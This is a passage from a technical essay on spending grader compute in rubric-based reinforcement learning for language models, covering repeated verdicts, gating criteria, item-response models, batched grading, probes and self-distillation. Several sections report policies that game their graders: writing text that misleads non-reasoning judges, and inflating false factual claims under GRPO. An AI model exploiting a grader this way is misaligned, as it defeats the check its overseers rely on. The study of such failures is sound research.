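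Repeating verdicts is therefore more useful on a criterion where the rollouts in a group differ than on one they all meet. The policy also learns only from criteria on which the rollouts differ. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, 60.5% of Medical criteria had identical verdicts across the group, so repeating only the rest would take about 40% of the compute of a full pass.

This shortcut can miss real differences. Suppose seven rollouts always pass a criterion and the eighth passes half the time. In half of such groups, all eight first verdicts will be passes, so the grader won't repeat the criterion. If the reward averages both verdicts when the grader does repeat it, the eighth rollout's expected score on that criterion will be 0.375 below the others' instead of 0.5 below.

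Choosing verdicts by their instability also misses confident mistakes that graders share, like those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. At a low temperature, repeated calls can agree even when the verdict depends on how the instructions are worded. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had a Qwen model compare pairs of answers under 48 versions of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the disagreement between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but their measure of how much verdicts depended on the wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Rewording the instructions for an extra call may therefore reveal more than repeating them exactly.

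Another option is to use a different grader, if there are labels to test it against. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) adds a grader only if it lowers the error on a labeled sample by more than a set threshold. On one set of difficult comparisons, this rule used 3.5 calls per item and reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the best single grader and 66.9% for all seven together. On another set, the rule stopped after one grader, and using all seven made accuracy slightly worse.

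### Sampling again after a disagreement

A simple sequential rule is to sample each verdict twice and take a third sample only if the first two differ. Under majority voting, this gives the same result as always taking three samples, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. When p is 0.8, the rule requires 2.32 calls on average instead of 3.

The rule saves calls only when the alternative is three full passes, because it starts with a complete second pass. For 100 verdicts with a disagreement rate of 2.5%, it uses about 203 calls, while grading once uses 100.

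Rules that stop sampling earlier can change the result. *BARS* (2026) describes a rule that stops when a set number of consecutive answers match, and otherwise takes the most common answer at a fixed limit. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested several rules on a 4-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions with up to 16 votes. A Bayesian rule changed 22 of 1,200 answers and lowered accuracy by 0.75 points. A rule that stopped only when the remaining votes could not change the result changed no answers. Running all 16 calls in parallel finished sooner than any sequential method, which matters when training cannot continue until the rewards are computed.

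Averaging introduces a bias that voting with exact stopping does not add. If the two-then-three rule averages all the samples it took, the expected verdict differs from p by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)/3

If the grader votes yes on a criterion with probability p = 0.8, the criterion's score averages 0.832 under this rule. The rule pushes scores away from one half because it keeps full credit when the first two votes are both yes, but samples a third vote when they disagree. The resulting bias of 0.032 is a third of the bias from a majority vote of three.

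The only way to remove the bias by changing the scores that the rule assigns is to count every disagreement as exactly one half, whatever the third sample shows. The third call is then wasted, and the method reduces to averaging two samples. An unbiased average that uses extra calls needs a sample size chosen before seeing the verdicts, perhaps from the criterion's weight or a separate pilot.

One-sided rules, such as repeating a failed verdict until it passes, are worse. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that stopping sooner when results are high biases the average upward. Its simplest example is sampling until the first success. If a grader did this with an answer that passes each time with probability p, the expected average verdict would be p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.40 when p is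 0.2. This would reward weak answers that only occasionally get past the grader, and the policy could learn to write more of them.

### Criteria that gate the reward

Some criteria, such as certain safety conditions, set the whole reward to zero when they fail, so they affect it much more than their rubric weights suggest. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 on everything else and passes the safety check in 95% of samples. Sampling that check once gives the reward a noise standard deviation of 0.20. If the check were an ordinary criterion worth a tenth of the total, the standard deviation from its noise would be 0.02.

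The allocation rule still works if we replace wⱼ/W with the change in reward when the verdict flips. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, an answer that satisfies more hard rules always outranks one that satisfies fewer, regardless of how they do on softer principles, so one wrong verdict on a hard rule can misrank two answers even if every other verdict is correct. The grader there can run programs to check mechanical criteria, which seems a better use of compute than sampling the same verdict several times.

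Grading the gate first also saves calls. If a fifth of answers fail it and the rubric has nine other criteria, skipping those nine for the failed answers saves an average of 1.8 calls per answer, almost enough for two extra samples of the gate on every answer.

How to combine the samples depends on whether it is worse to pass a dangerous answer or to reject a safe one. If a single check would pass a dangerous answer 20% of the time, requiring three passes out of three lowers that to 0.8%. If a single check would pass a safe answer 95% of the time, the same rule rejects that answer 14% of the time.

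*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) uses an all-must-pass rubric, where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of criteria at random, a perfect answer to ten criteria passes only 90.4% of the time. Sampling each failed criterion twice more, and reversing the failure only if both new samples pass, raises this to 99.8% and adds about 0.2 grader calls per answer. An answer with one real flaw that the grader catches 80% of the time also passes more often, 23.2% instead of 20%. Resampling only failures biases the grader toward passing answers, but with this kind of rubric the gain in accuracy on good answers is probably worth it.

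Training results suggest being careful with hard gates. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, trained two policies on three benchmarks, with three runs per setting. Hard gating averaged 64.0 and 64.1, below the 66.4 and 66.6 from simply adding up the criteria. Their own method, GEAR, reached 72.6 and 73.9. It multiplies a criterion's score by

q + (1 − q)λ

for each criterion it depends on, where q is the estimated probability that the condition holds and λ is the share of credit to keep if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when graders are noisy, though the comparison doesn't separate random noise from consistent mistakes or from the value of partial credit. Averaging repeated samples of a gate would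 be a natural way to estimate q.

### Rubric Response Theory

Another approach is to skip some criteria altogether. Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the method of Yazdani and colleagues, borrows a model from educational testing in which each question gives evidence about a student's ability. Here each criterion gives evidence about the quality zᵢ of rollout i. The chance that the rollout meets criterion j is

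Pᵢⱼ = Φ(aⱼ(zᵢ − bⱼ))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal function. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Yazdani and colleagues fit it to stored verdicts before training, and some versions keep updating it as new verdicts arrive.

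RRT then estimates the quality that best explains an answer's verdicts, starting from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and uses this estimate as the reward. For example, if two criteria each have a discrimination of 1 and their difficulties are 0 and 2, an answer that meets only the easier one gets a reward of 0.43, while one that meets only the harder one gets 0.62. The usual sum would give both answers the same reward if the criteria had equal points.

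The model also estimates how informative an ungraded criterion would be. Its Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a verdict would locate the answer's quality, is

Iⱼ(zᵢ) = aⱼ²φ(u)² / (Pᵢⱼ(1 − Pᵢⱼ)), with u = aⱼ(zᵢ − bⱼ)

where φ is the normal density. With a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.64 when the chance of passing is 50%, 0.34 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the same chance of passing.

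Computerized exams have long chosen questions this way. Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that each student's next question should be the one with the most Fisher information, as *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) recounts. RRT applies the idea to a group of rollouts. It estimates each rollout's quality, totals each remaining criterion's information across the group, and has the grader mark all the rollouts on the criterion with the highest total. It then updates the quality estimates and chooses again until the budget runs out. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses a similar model to choose criteria for evaluation, and proves that its method never keeps a criterion that a zero-variance filter would reject.

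Fisher information and the repetition rule both favor probabilities near one half. In the repetition rule, p describes how the grader's verdict varies on one fixed answer, whereas in RRT, P describes how likely an answer of a given quality is to pass. Whether such an answer passes can be uncertain even if the grader is perfectly consistent. RRT is therefore a way to choose which criteria to grade once, rather than which to grade a second time.

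The method also assumes that all criteria measure a single underlying quality. A safety criterion that 99% of answers meet carries little information, so RRT would tend to skip it, and the policy could start violating it unnoticed. Always grading the criteria that every answer must meet guards against this.

### Half the criteria

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on one medical data set, two science data sets, and the human-written RubricBench. The first three each had 5,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts, while RubricBench had 847 and 150. Each run used eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The scores below are percentages of the available points, averaged over the four data sets. Every RRT run in the table froze the network that predicts difficulty and discrimination.

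| Reward | Criteria graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | All | 73.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Random half | 71.4 |
| RRT | All | 75.2 |
| RRT | 80%, chosen by information | 74.9 |
| RRT | Half, chosen by information | 73.9 |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2 |

When grading half the criteria, RRT came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading. It made 49% fewer grader requests per step on both the medical set (3,916 instead of 7,685) and the main science set (3,515 instead of 6,895). The median step took 23.5% less time on the medical set and 28.7% less on the science set.

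The headline comparison overstates the benefit of choosing criteria by information, because it also changes the reward. At half the budget, switching from ordinary GRPO to RRT with random criteria added 1.8 points, and choosing the criteria by information added another 0.7. This half-budget version scored 1.3 points lower than RRT with the full rubric.

Yazdani and colleagues trained each condition only once. They averaged scores over three sets of test answers and gave confidence intervals, but these don't cover variation between training runs of the same setup, so a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

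A separate test measured how closely the advantages from a partial rubric matched those from the full one. RRT could skip 21% of criteria on average and still reach a correlation of 95%, compared with 10% for random selection. Skipping half the rubric therefore changes the updates noticeably, even if the final scores don't drop. The count of requests also leaves out the grading that produced the stored verdicts, because it starts after the network has been fitted.

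### The price of grading in these runs

The cost appendix gives median times for each step. With ordinary GRPO on the medical set, grading took 1,451 of 2,274 seconds and generation took 460. On the main science set, grading took 1,520 of 2,381 seconds and generation took 427. In both cases, grading took 64% of the step, or about 1.8 times as long as everything else combined.

This ratio describes waiting time under one setup. Sending more than eight grader requests at a time could lower the ratio a lot if the provider allowed it. In one measured medical step, rate limits blocked 739 attempts, which suggests the provider may not have allowed many more requests at once.

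The ratio could be different in dollars. Outside grading, a medical step used about 1.8 GPU-hours, or $3.70 at an assumed $2 per hour. The grading requests contained roughly 8.8 million input tokens. At the Gemini 3 Flash prices used earlier, grading would cost about $4.50, or 1.2 times as much as the rest of the step. GPT-5.5 is presumably more expensive, which would raise the ratio.

At a ratio of 1.8, a second full pass is worthwhile only if the reliability of one pass is below about 22%. When Yazdani and colleagues repeated the grading, ordinary rubric scores kept the same order for 77.5% of the separated pairs of rollouts on the medical set, 70.6% on the main science set and 63.8% on the other science set. If each figure comes from comparing two gradings and the scores are roughly normal, these correspond to reliabilities of about 76%, 60% and 42%. Ties make the conversion unreliable,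 especially for the last set, but all three estimates are well above 22%.

Grader noise isn't always negligible. At a price ratio of 0.3, the threshold is 62.5%, so a second pass could be worthwhile on both science sets.

### Repeats, rollouts or nothing

When grading a rollout takes 1.8 times as much compute as generating it, halving the rubric cuts the compute per graded rollout by about a third, so the same compute budget could cover nearly 12 rollouts per prompt instead of 8. The measured step times imply a smaller increase, to 10 or 11. Yazdani and colleagues kept groups of eight and used the saving to shorten each step instead of adding rollouts.

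More rollouts can make up for a partial rubric only if its rewards still closely follow those from the full rubric. If the advantages from the two rubrics have a correlation r, and the rest of the variation in the partial rubric's advantages is unrelated noise, each rollout is worth about r² as much as one graded on the full rubric. Halving the rubric is then worthwhile if r is above roughly 0.82. RRT reached a 95% correlation using 79% of the criteria. At that level, the compute saved and the information lost nearly cancel, leaving a net gain of about 4%, which would hardly be noticeable.

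Using the saved calls to repeat other verdicts is usually worse than grading the skipped criteria. If 80% of rollouts meet a criterion, skipping it discards a verdict whose variance between rollouts is 0.16. Repeating an average verdict, with a disagreement rate of 2.5%, removes only about 0.006 of noise variance. The other verdicts recover only a little of the missing information. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted a criterion's verdict from the rest of the rubric, the prediction ranked a rollout that met the criterion above one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

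The exception is a criterion like the heavy one in the worked example. Even at a price ratio of 1.8, sampling that criterion five times lowers the gradient variance by 38% at equal compute, while a second pass over the whole rubric raises the variance by about 11%. If a rubric has no such criterion and the run is already waiting on its grader, it may be best to leave the saved calls unused.

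## Making each verdict cheaper

Choosing verdicts carefully doesn't reduce the compute each one takes. If grading a rollout once against the full rubric takes 1.8 times as much compute as generating it, that single pass still uses 64% of the budget, so reducing the compute per verdict could help more than improving the allocation.

With a fixed compute budget and one grader pass per rollout, cutting the compute for each pass from 2.4 times that of generating a rollout to 0.3 times increases the number of rollouts from 8 to about 21. A further tenfold cut, to 0.03 times, adds only about a quarter more rollouts, because generation already uses most of the budget at 0.3.

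Reducing the compute per grading pass also justifies more passes, but the best number grows only as the square root of the reduction factor. In the earlier example, the grader has 90% agreement and answers typically differ from the group's average by 1.5 criteria. Cutting the compute per pass from 0.3 to 0.03 of a rollout raises the best number of passes from one to three and lowers the gradient variance by 26%. Keeping one pass and using all the saved compute for more rollouts would lower it by 21%, so most of the benefit doesn't require repeated grading.

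A grader that uses less compute usually makes different mistakes. Suppose a careful grader takes as much compute as a rollout and a quick one takes a tenth as much. The compute for 8 rollouts with the careful grader covers 14.5 with the quick one. If a single rollout contributes variance V in both cases, the gradient variance falls from V/8 to V/14.5, a gain of 0.056V. The quick grader gives a lower squared error on this group if its systematic error adds less than 0.056V. Averaged over 100 groups in which it makes the same kind of mistake, the gain in variance shrinks to 0.00056V, but the systematic error stays the same size. The quick grader can therefore do better in a short pilot and worse in the full run.

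### Several criteria in one call

Grading the whole rubric in one reply is the simplest saving, and it explains the difference between the two price ratios estimated for *RubricEM*, 0.3 and 2.4. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how this affects training. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science rubrics with 8 rollouts per prompt. The grader, either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, marked the criteria in separate calls or all in one call. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the policies on two test sets per subject, giving 16 matched comparisons of the two grading methods.

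Batching the criteria gave the higher average score in six of the 16 comparisons. On a 100-point scale, it lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points with the 3-billion-parameter grader and 0.4 points with GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and grader, each method scored higher in two of four comparisons.

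The effect on silent groups was clearer. The table gives their share over the first 80 training steps.

| Grader | Policy | Medicine, separate calls | Medicine, one call | Science, separate calls | Science, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.4% | 10.4% | 2.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.4% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
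| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

The small grader probably caused most of these ties by becoming more lenient when it graded the whole rubric at once. It marked more criteria as met at every position in the list, but the increase was much larger in the early and middle positions than near the end. A criterion marked as met for every rollout no longer distinguishes between them, so the criteria near the top of the list lose influence. Shuffling the criteria for each group, but keeping the same order for all of its rollouts, would at least spread this effect evenly across the criteria.

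Batching seems to be riskier when answers are long. Peng and colleagues tested it with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. On research reports, accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. On records of coding agents' work, which are about seven times as long, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. In such a call, the grader has to make several decisions using evidence scattered through one long record.

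Unfortunately, these are also the cases where batching saves the most. At the Gemini 3 Flash prices used earlier, reading a 49,400-token record ten times costs about 25 cents, compared with 2.5 cents for reading it once. Prompt caching could save much of that difference while keeping the decisions separate.

### Errors within one call

Batching may also make the reward noisier by making errors on different criteria more correlated. The grader bases all its verdicts on one reading and writes each verdict after the earlier ones, so one overly generous verdict may make several later ones too generous as well.

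Whether batching still reduces noise on the same budget depends on how much it saves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls with Luna cost 1.82 times as much as one batched call, so two batched passes cost about 1.1 times as much as one pass of separate calls. If single verdicts are equally noisy either way, the two batched passes leave less noise only when the correlation is below 0.11. With the eightfold price difference estimated for *RubricEM*, eight batched passes cost the same as one separate pass and leave less noise as long as the correlation is below 0.78.

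Zhang and colleagues found that batching made single verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight settings, but this doesn't show how correlated the errors are across verdicts. One could estimate the correlation by grading a sample of answers several times in batched calls and comparing the variance of each answer's total reward with the sum of the variances of its weighted verdicts. The variance of the total would be larger if errors tended to go in the same direction.

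Systematic errors can also be correlated across criteria. If a confident tone raises the grader's scores on every criterion, averaging over criteria doesn't remove the error.

### Shorter replies

A grader that explains its verdict produces far more text than one that returns only the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared graders that gave the explanation before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Leaving out the explanation did not clearly lower policy scores. Policies trained on the verdict alone scored higher than those trained with the explanation first in eight of 16 comparisons, lower in seven and the same in one.

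Putting the verdict first and the explanation second gave the best or joint best score in 12 of the 16. This format can be almost as cheap as the verdict alone. A language model writes its tokens in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't change it. The training program could stop the grader as soon as the verdict appears and get the same reward. Any advantage over the verdict-only format must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. (A grader that reasons before its reply, as GPT-OSS-20B can, would still have to write that reasoning.)

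### A small grader that writes nothing

The 1.7-billion-parameter grader from the study of small graders by Xie and colleagues writes no text. It reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear classifier, called the probe, takes one layer's hidden state for the last token and returns the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward uses that probability directly.

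Only the probe needs training. For the reinforcement learning runs, Xie and colleagues fitted it to GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers. These 3,766 labels cost about $2.43. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 800 steps with 4 rollouts per prompt and had GPT-4o score it on 100 held-out science questions.

The first three columns of results show how well different graders matched GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers. They are measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The last column shows the score of a policy trained with the probe.

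| Grader size (parameters) | Written verdict | Yes/no token probabilities | Probe | Policy trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training and 0.594 after training with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model. Training with the small probe instead produced a policy that scored 0.643, and grading took less than a tenth of the time it took with the larger grader.

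The saving is more convincing than the gain in quality. Each result comes from one training run, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662). The comparison also favors the probe because GPT-4o scored the final policies, and the probe, unlike the larger grader, was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. A fairer test would fine-tune both graders on the same labels and use a different model for the final scores.

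The 8-billion-parameter probe was an accurate grader that trained a poor policy. It matched GPT-4o best on the fixed answers, but near the end of training its rewards averaged 1.000, while GPT-4o scored the policy at only 0.506 on the held-out questions. In all eight groups that Xie and colleagues inspected, every answer earned more than 0.95, and the typical standard deviation within a group was 0.0005. They suggest that such small differences gave the policy little to learn from. Standard GRPO would scale these differences up to full-sized advantages, so the policy may instead have learned from variation unrelated to quality.

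A probe samples no text, so a second pass over the same answer returns nearly the same number. One pass is therefore best however much compute a pass takes, and the compute saved should go to rollouts. Fitting a probe takes so little compute that refitting it for a new subject seems sensible. A probe fitted to science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted to medical rubrics.

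### Reading the probability of a verdict

A grader that does write its verdict can also avoid sampling noise. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. If the reply is just "yes" or "no", the training program can read the two probabilities and compute

q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The average of many samples at temperature 1 would approach this value, so a single call can replace repeated sampling, although rounding causes small differences between calls. The method requires a provider that returns token probabilities, and not all do.

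An exact q can still be inaccurate. Rounding it to yes or no at 50% gives the verdict the grader would write at temperature zero. The higher scores for token probabilities in the table, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, therefore presumably come mostly from the difference in prompts. The prompt for token probabilities asked for the word "Yes" or "No", while the prompt for written verdicts asked for a 0 or 1 inside a formatting command.

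Token probabilities help much less if the grader reasons before its verdict. The probability it gives at the end depends on the reasoning it has just written, and another call could produce different reasoning and a different probability. If q_z is the chance of "yes" after reasoning z, the variance of one sampled verdict splits into two parts:

q(1 − q) = average of q_z(1 − q_z) + variance of q_z

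Reading the grader's probability of saying yes, instead of sampling a verdict, removes only the variance that remains after the reasoning is fixed. Suppose a grader says yes 80% of the time overall, and its reasoning always leaves it either 95% or 5% likely to say yes. A sampled verdict has a variance of 0.16. Reading the probability lowers this to 0.11, about the same reduction as averaging 1.4 sampled verdicts. If the reasoning leaves the grader 99% or 1% likely to say yes, the variance falls by only 6%. Reducing the remaining variance requires generating new chains of reasoning, each of which takes the full amount of compute.

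A finer rating scale can also draw more information from each grader call. Zhang and colleagues had graders rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it as met or not. The trained policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B, and silent groups became rarer in seven of eight settings.

### Two cheap graders together

*Judging the Judges* combines token probabilities from two inexpensive graders, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini. Each reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5 without an explanation. From the probabilities of the five ratings, the training program computes each grader's expected rating and its variance v. The reward is an average of the two expected ratings with weights 1/(1 + v), so a grader counts for less when its probabilities are spread more widely across the ratings.

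For example, a grader that puts 60% probability on a rating of 4 and 40% on 5 has an expected rating of 4.4 and a weight of 0.81. A grader split evenly between 2 and 5 has an expected rating of 3.5 and a weight of 0.31. The weighted average of the two expected ratings is 4.15, compared with 3.95 for a plain average.

A filter then removes rollouts on which the graders disagree strongly. On medical questions, the limit on disagreement is 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The filter replaces the reward of any rollout above the limit with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group, which makes the rollout's advantage zero.

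The table gives HealthBench scores for a 4-billion-parameter policy after 100 steps and 6,400 rollouts. The costs listed for DeepSeek alone and GPT-4o mini alone are each model's share of the cost of the combined run.

| Training reward | HealthBench score | Grading cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | $3.47 |
| Both, weighted, no filter | 0.330 | $4.46 |
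| Both, weighted, with filter | 0.364 | $4.46 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.335 | $18.42 |

If a run takes 8 H100-hours, or $16 at $2 an hour, these costs give price ratios of about 0.06 for GPT-4o mini, 0.28 for the pair and 1.15 for GPT-4o. The pair did better than GPT-4o at about a quarter of the grading cost. On GPQA Diamond, the pair scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training seeds.

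Most of the benefit depends on the filter. A plain average of DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.307, between the graders' individual scores of 0.338 and 0.296, and adding the filter raised it to 0.347. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the rollouts the filter removed, so the two graders differed in strictness, which repeated samples from either one would not have revealed. But the filter removes rollouts only after they have been generated and graded, so it doesn't save that compute. On science questions, with a looser limit, it removed 24% of rollouts.

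The size of the gain is doubtful because small changes to the method had large effects. Lowering the limit from 30% to 25% of the scale cut the score on half of HealthBench from 0.365 to 0.235, below the untrained policy's score. Replacing the variance-based weights with each grader's highest probability had a similar effect. Some of these runs may have failed for unrelated reasons, in which case the gain of 0.025 could also be due to chance. The gain doesn't seem to come from using GPT-4o mini as both a training grader and the final evaluator, since the pair still ranked first when a model from another family graded the same answers.

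### One strong verdict or several weak ones

Repeated samples from a weak grader often can't match one verdict from a strong one. The largest gain from voting that Peng and colleagues measured was 4.0 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash on coding. That would raise the model's score from 81.3 to about 85, still below the 89.4 that GPT-5.4 scores with a single verdict.

A grader can also become stronger by reasoning for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict the overall score it would give an answer, from 0 to 9. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. For both kinds, the reward was an expected score calculated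 from token probabilities.

Every policy trained with a grader that scored without reasoning first eventually exploited that grader. The training reward kept rising while the standard grader's scores fell. Larger graders only delayed this. When policies were trained with reasoning graders, the standard grader's scores kept rising too.

Accuracy on fixed answers did not predict this difference. A 14-billion-parameter grader that scored without reasoning first, but had a rubric in its prompt, agreed with the standard grader slightly more than an 8-billion-parameter grader that reasoned (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897 versus 0.893). Policies still exploited the 14-billion-parameter grader.

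The reasoning took 982 tokens per score. Shortening it to 43 tokens lowered the agreement to 0.799 and let the policy exploit the grader more. If generating tokens accounted for most of the compute, one long-reasoning score would use as much as about 23 short ones. Averaging 23 short ones would make the reward steadier, but it would not change the expected score that the policy had learned to exploit. This follows from how averaging works, as Liu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

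One experiment reserved 32 GPUs for training the policy and another 32 for the reasoning grader. If both sets were equally busy, the ratio of grading compute to policy compute was about 1. At that ratio, a second grading pass would be worthwhile only if a single pass was very unreliable.

However, Liu and colleagues found that the policies earned high scores from the standard grader by writing text that misled it, not by giving good answers. The same text also misled GPT-4.1 on another benchmark. Reasoning had made the small graders match the standard grader more closely, including its weaknesses. When reasoning graders were trained without examples of the standard grader's reasoning, policies exploited them in much the same way as they exploited graders that scored without reasoning.

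### Training on a rubric without a grader

One way to save grading compute is to train without verdicts. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer as if it had seen the rubric. The method is based on the observation that a model scores 31 to 46 points higher on a rubric when it can see the rubric while answering.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student is given only the question and writes one answer. The teacher, whose weights never change, is given the question and the rubric. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer.

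Rezaei and colleagues compared this with GRPO on four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and GPT-5.4 scored the final policies.

| Method | Average gain, medical | Average gain, science | Grader calls, medical | Grader calls, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +5.9 points | +4.5 points | About 1.0 million | About 1.6 million |
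| Self-distillation | +6.1 points | +4.9 points | 0 | 0 |

GRPO and self-distillation are about equal on average, though most results come from a single run. They differed more on individual models. On HealthBench, for example, GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points and self-distillation did not raise it. Self-distillation used much less compute in every case. At a price ratio of 0.3, GRPO uses about as much compute per prompt as 21 ungraded rollouts, while self-distillation uses one rollout and the teacher's reading of it.

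Avoiding the grader also removed one source of exploitation. On a set of medical questions, GRPO raised the number of factual claims per answer from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%. Self-distillation raised them less, to 25.8 claims and 35.1%. A language model checked these claims, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The method's main limit is that the teacher is no more capable than the original model with the rubric in view. The students recovered only about 20% of the benefit of seeing the rubric for medical questions and 11% for science. Measuring how much the rubric helps the untrained model takes little compute and helps judge whether the method is worth trying.

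A stronger grader can still be worth the compute it uses. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader for a 7-billion-parameter policy, GRPO scored 39.2 on science, compared with 35.9 for self-distillation. On medical questions, GRPO with the stronger grader only about matched self-distillation, scoring 36.7 compared with 36.8.
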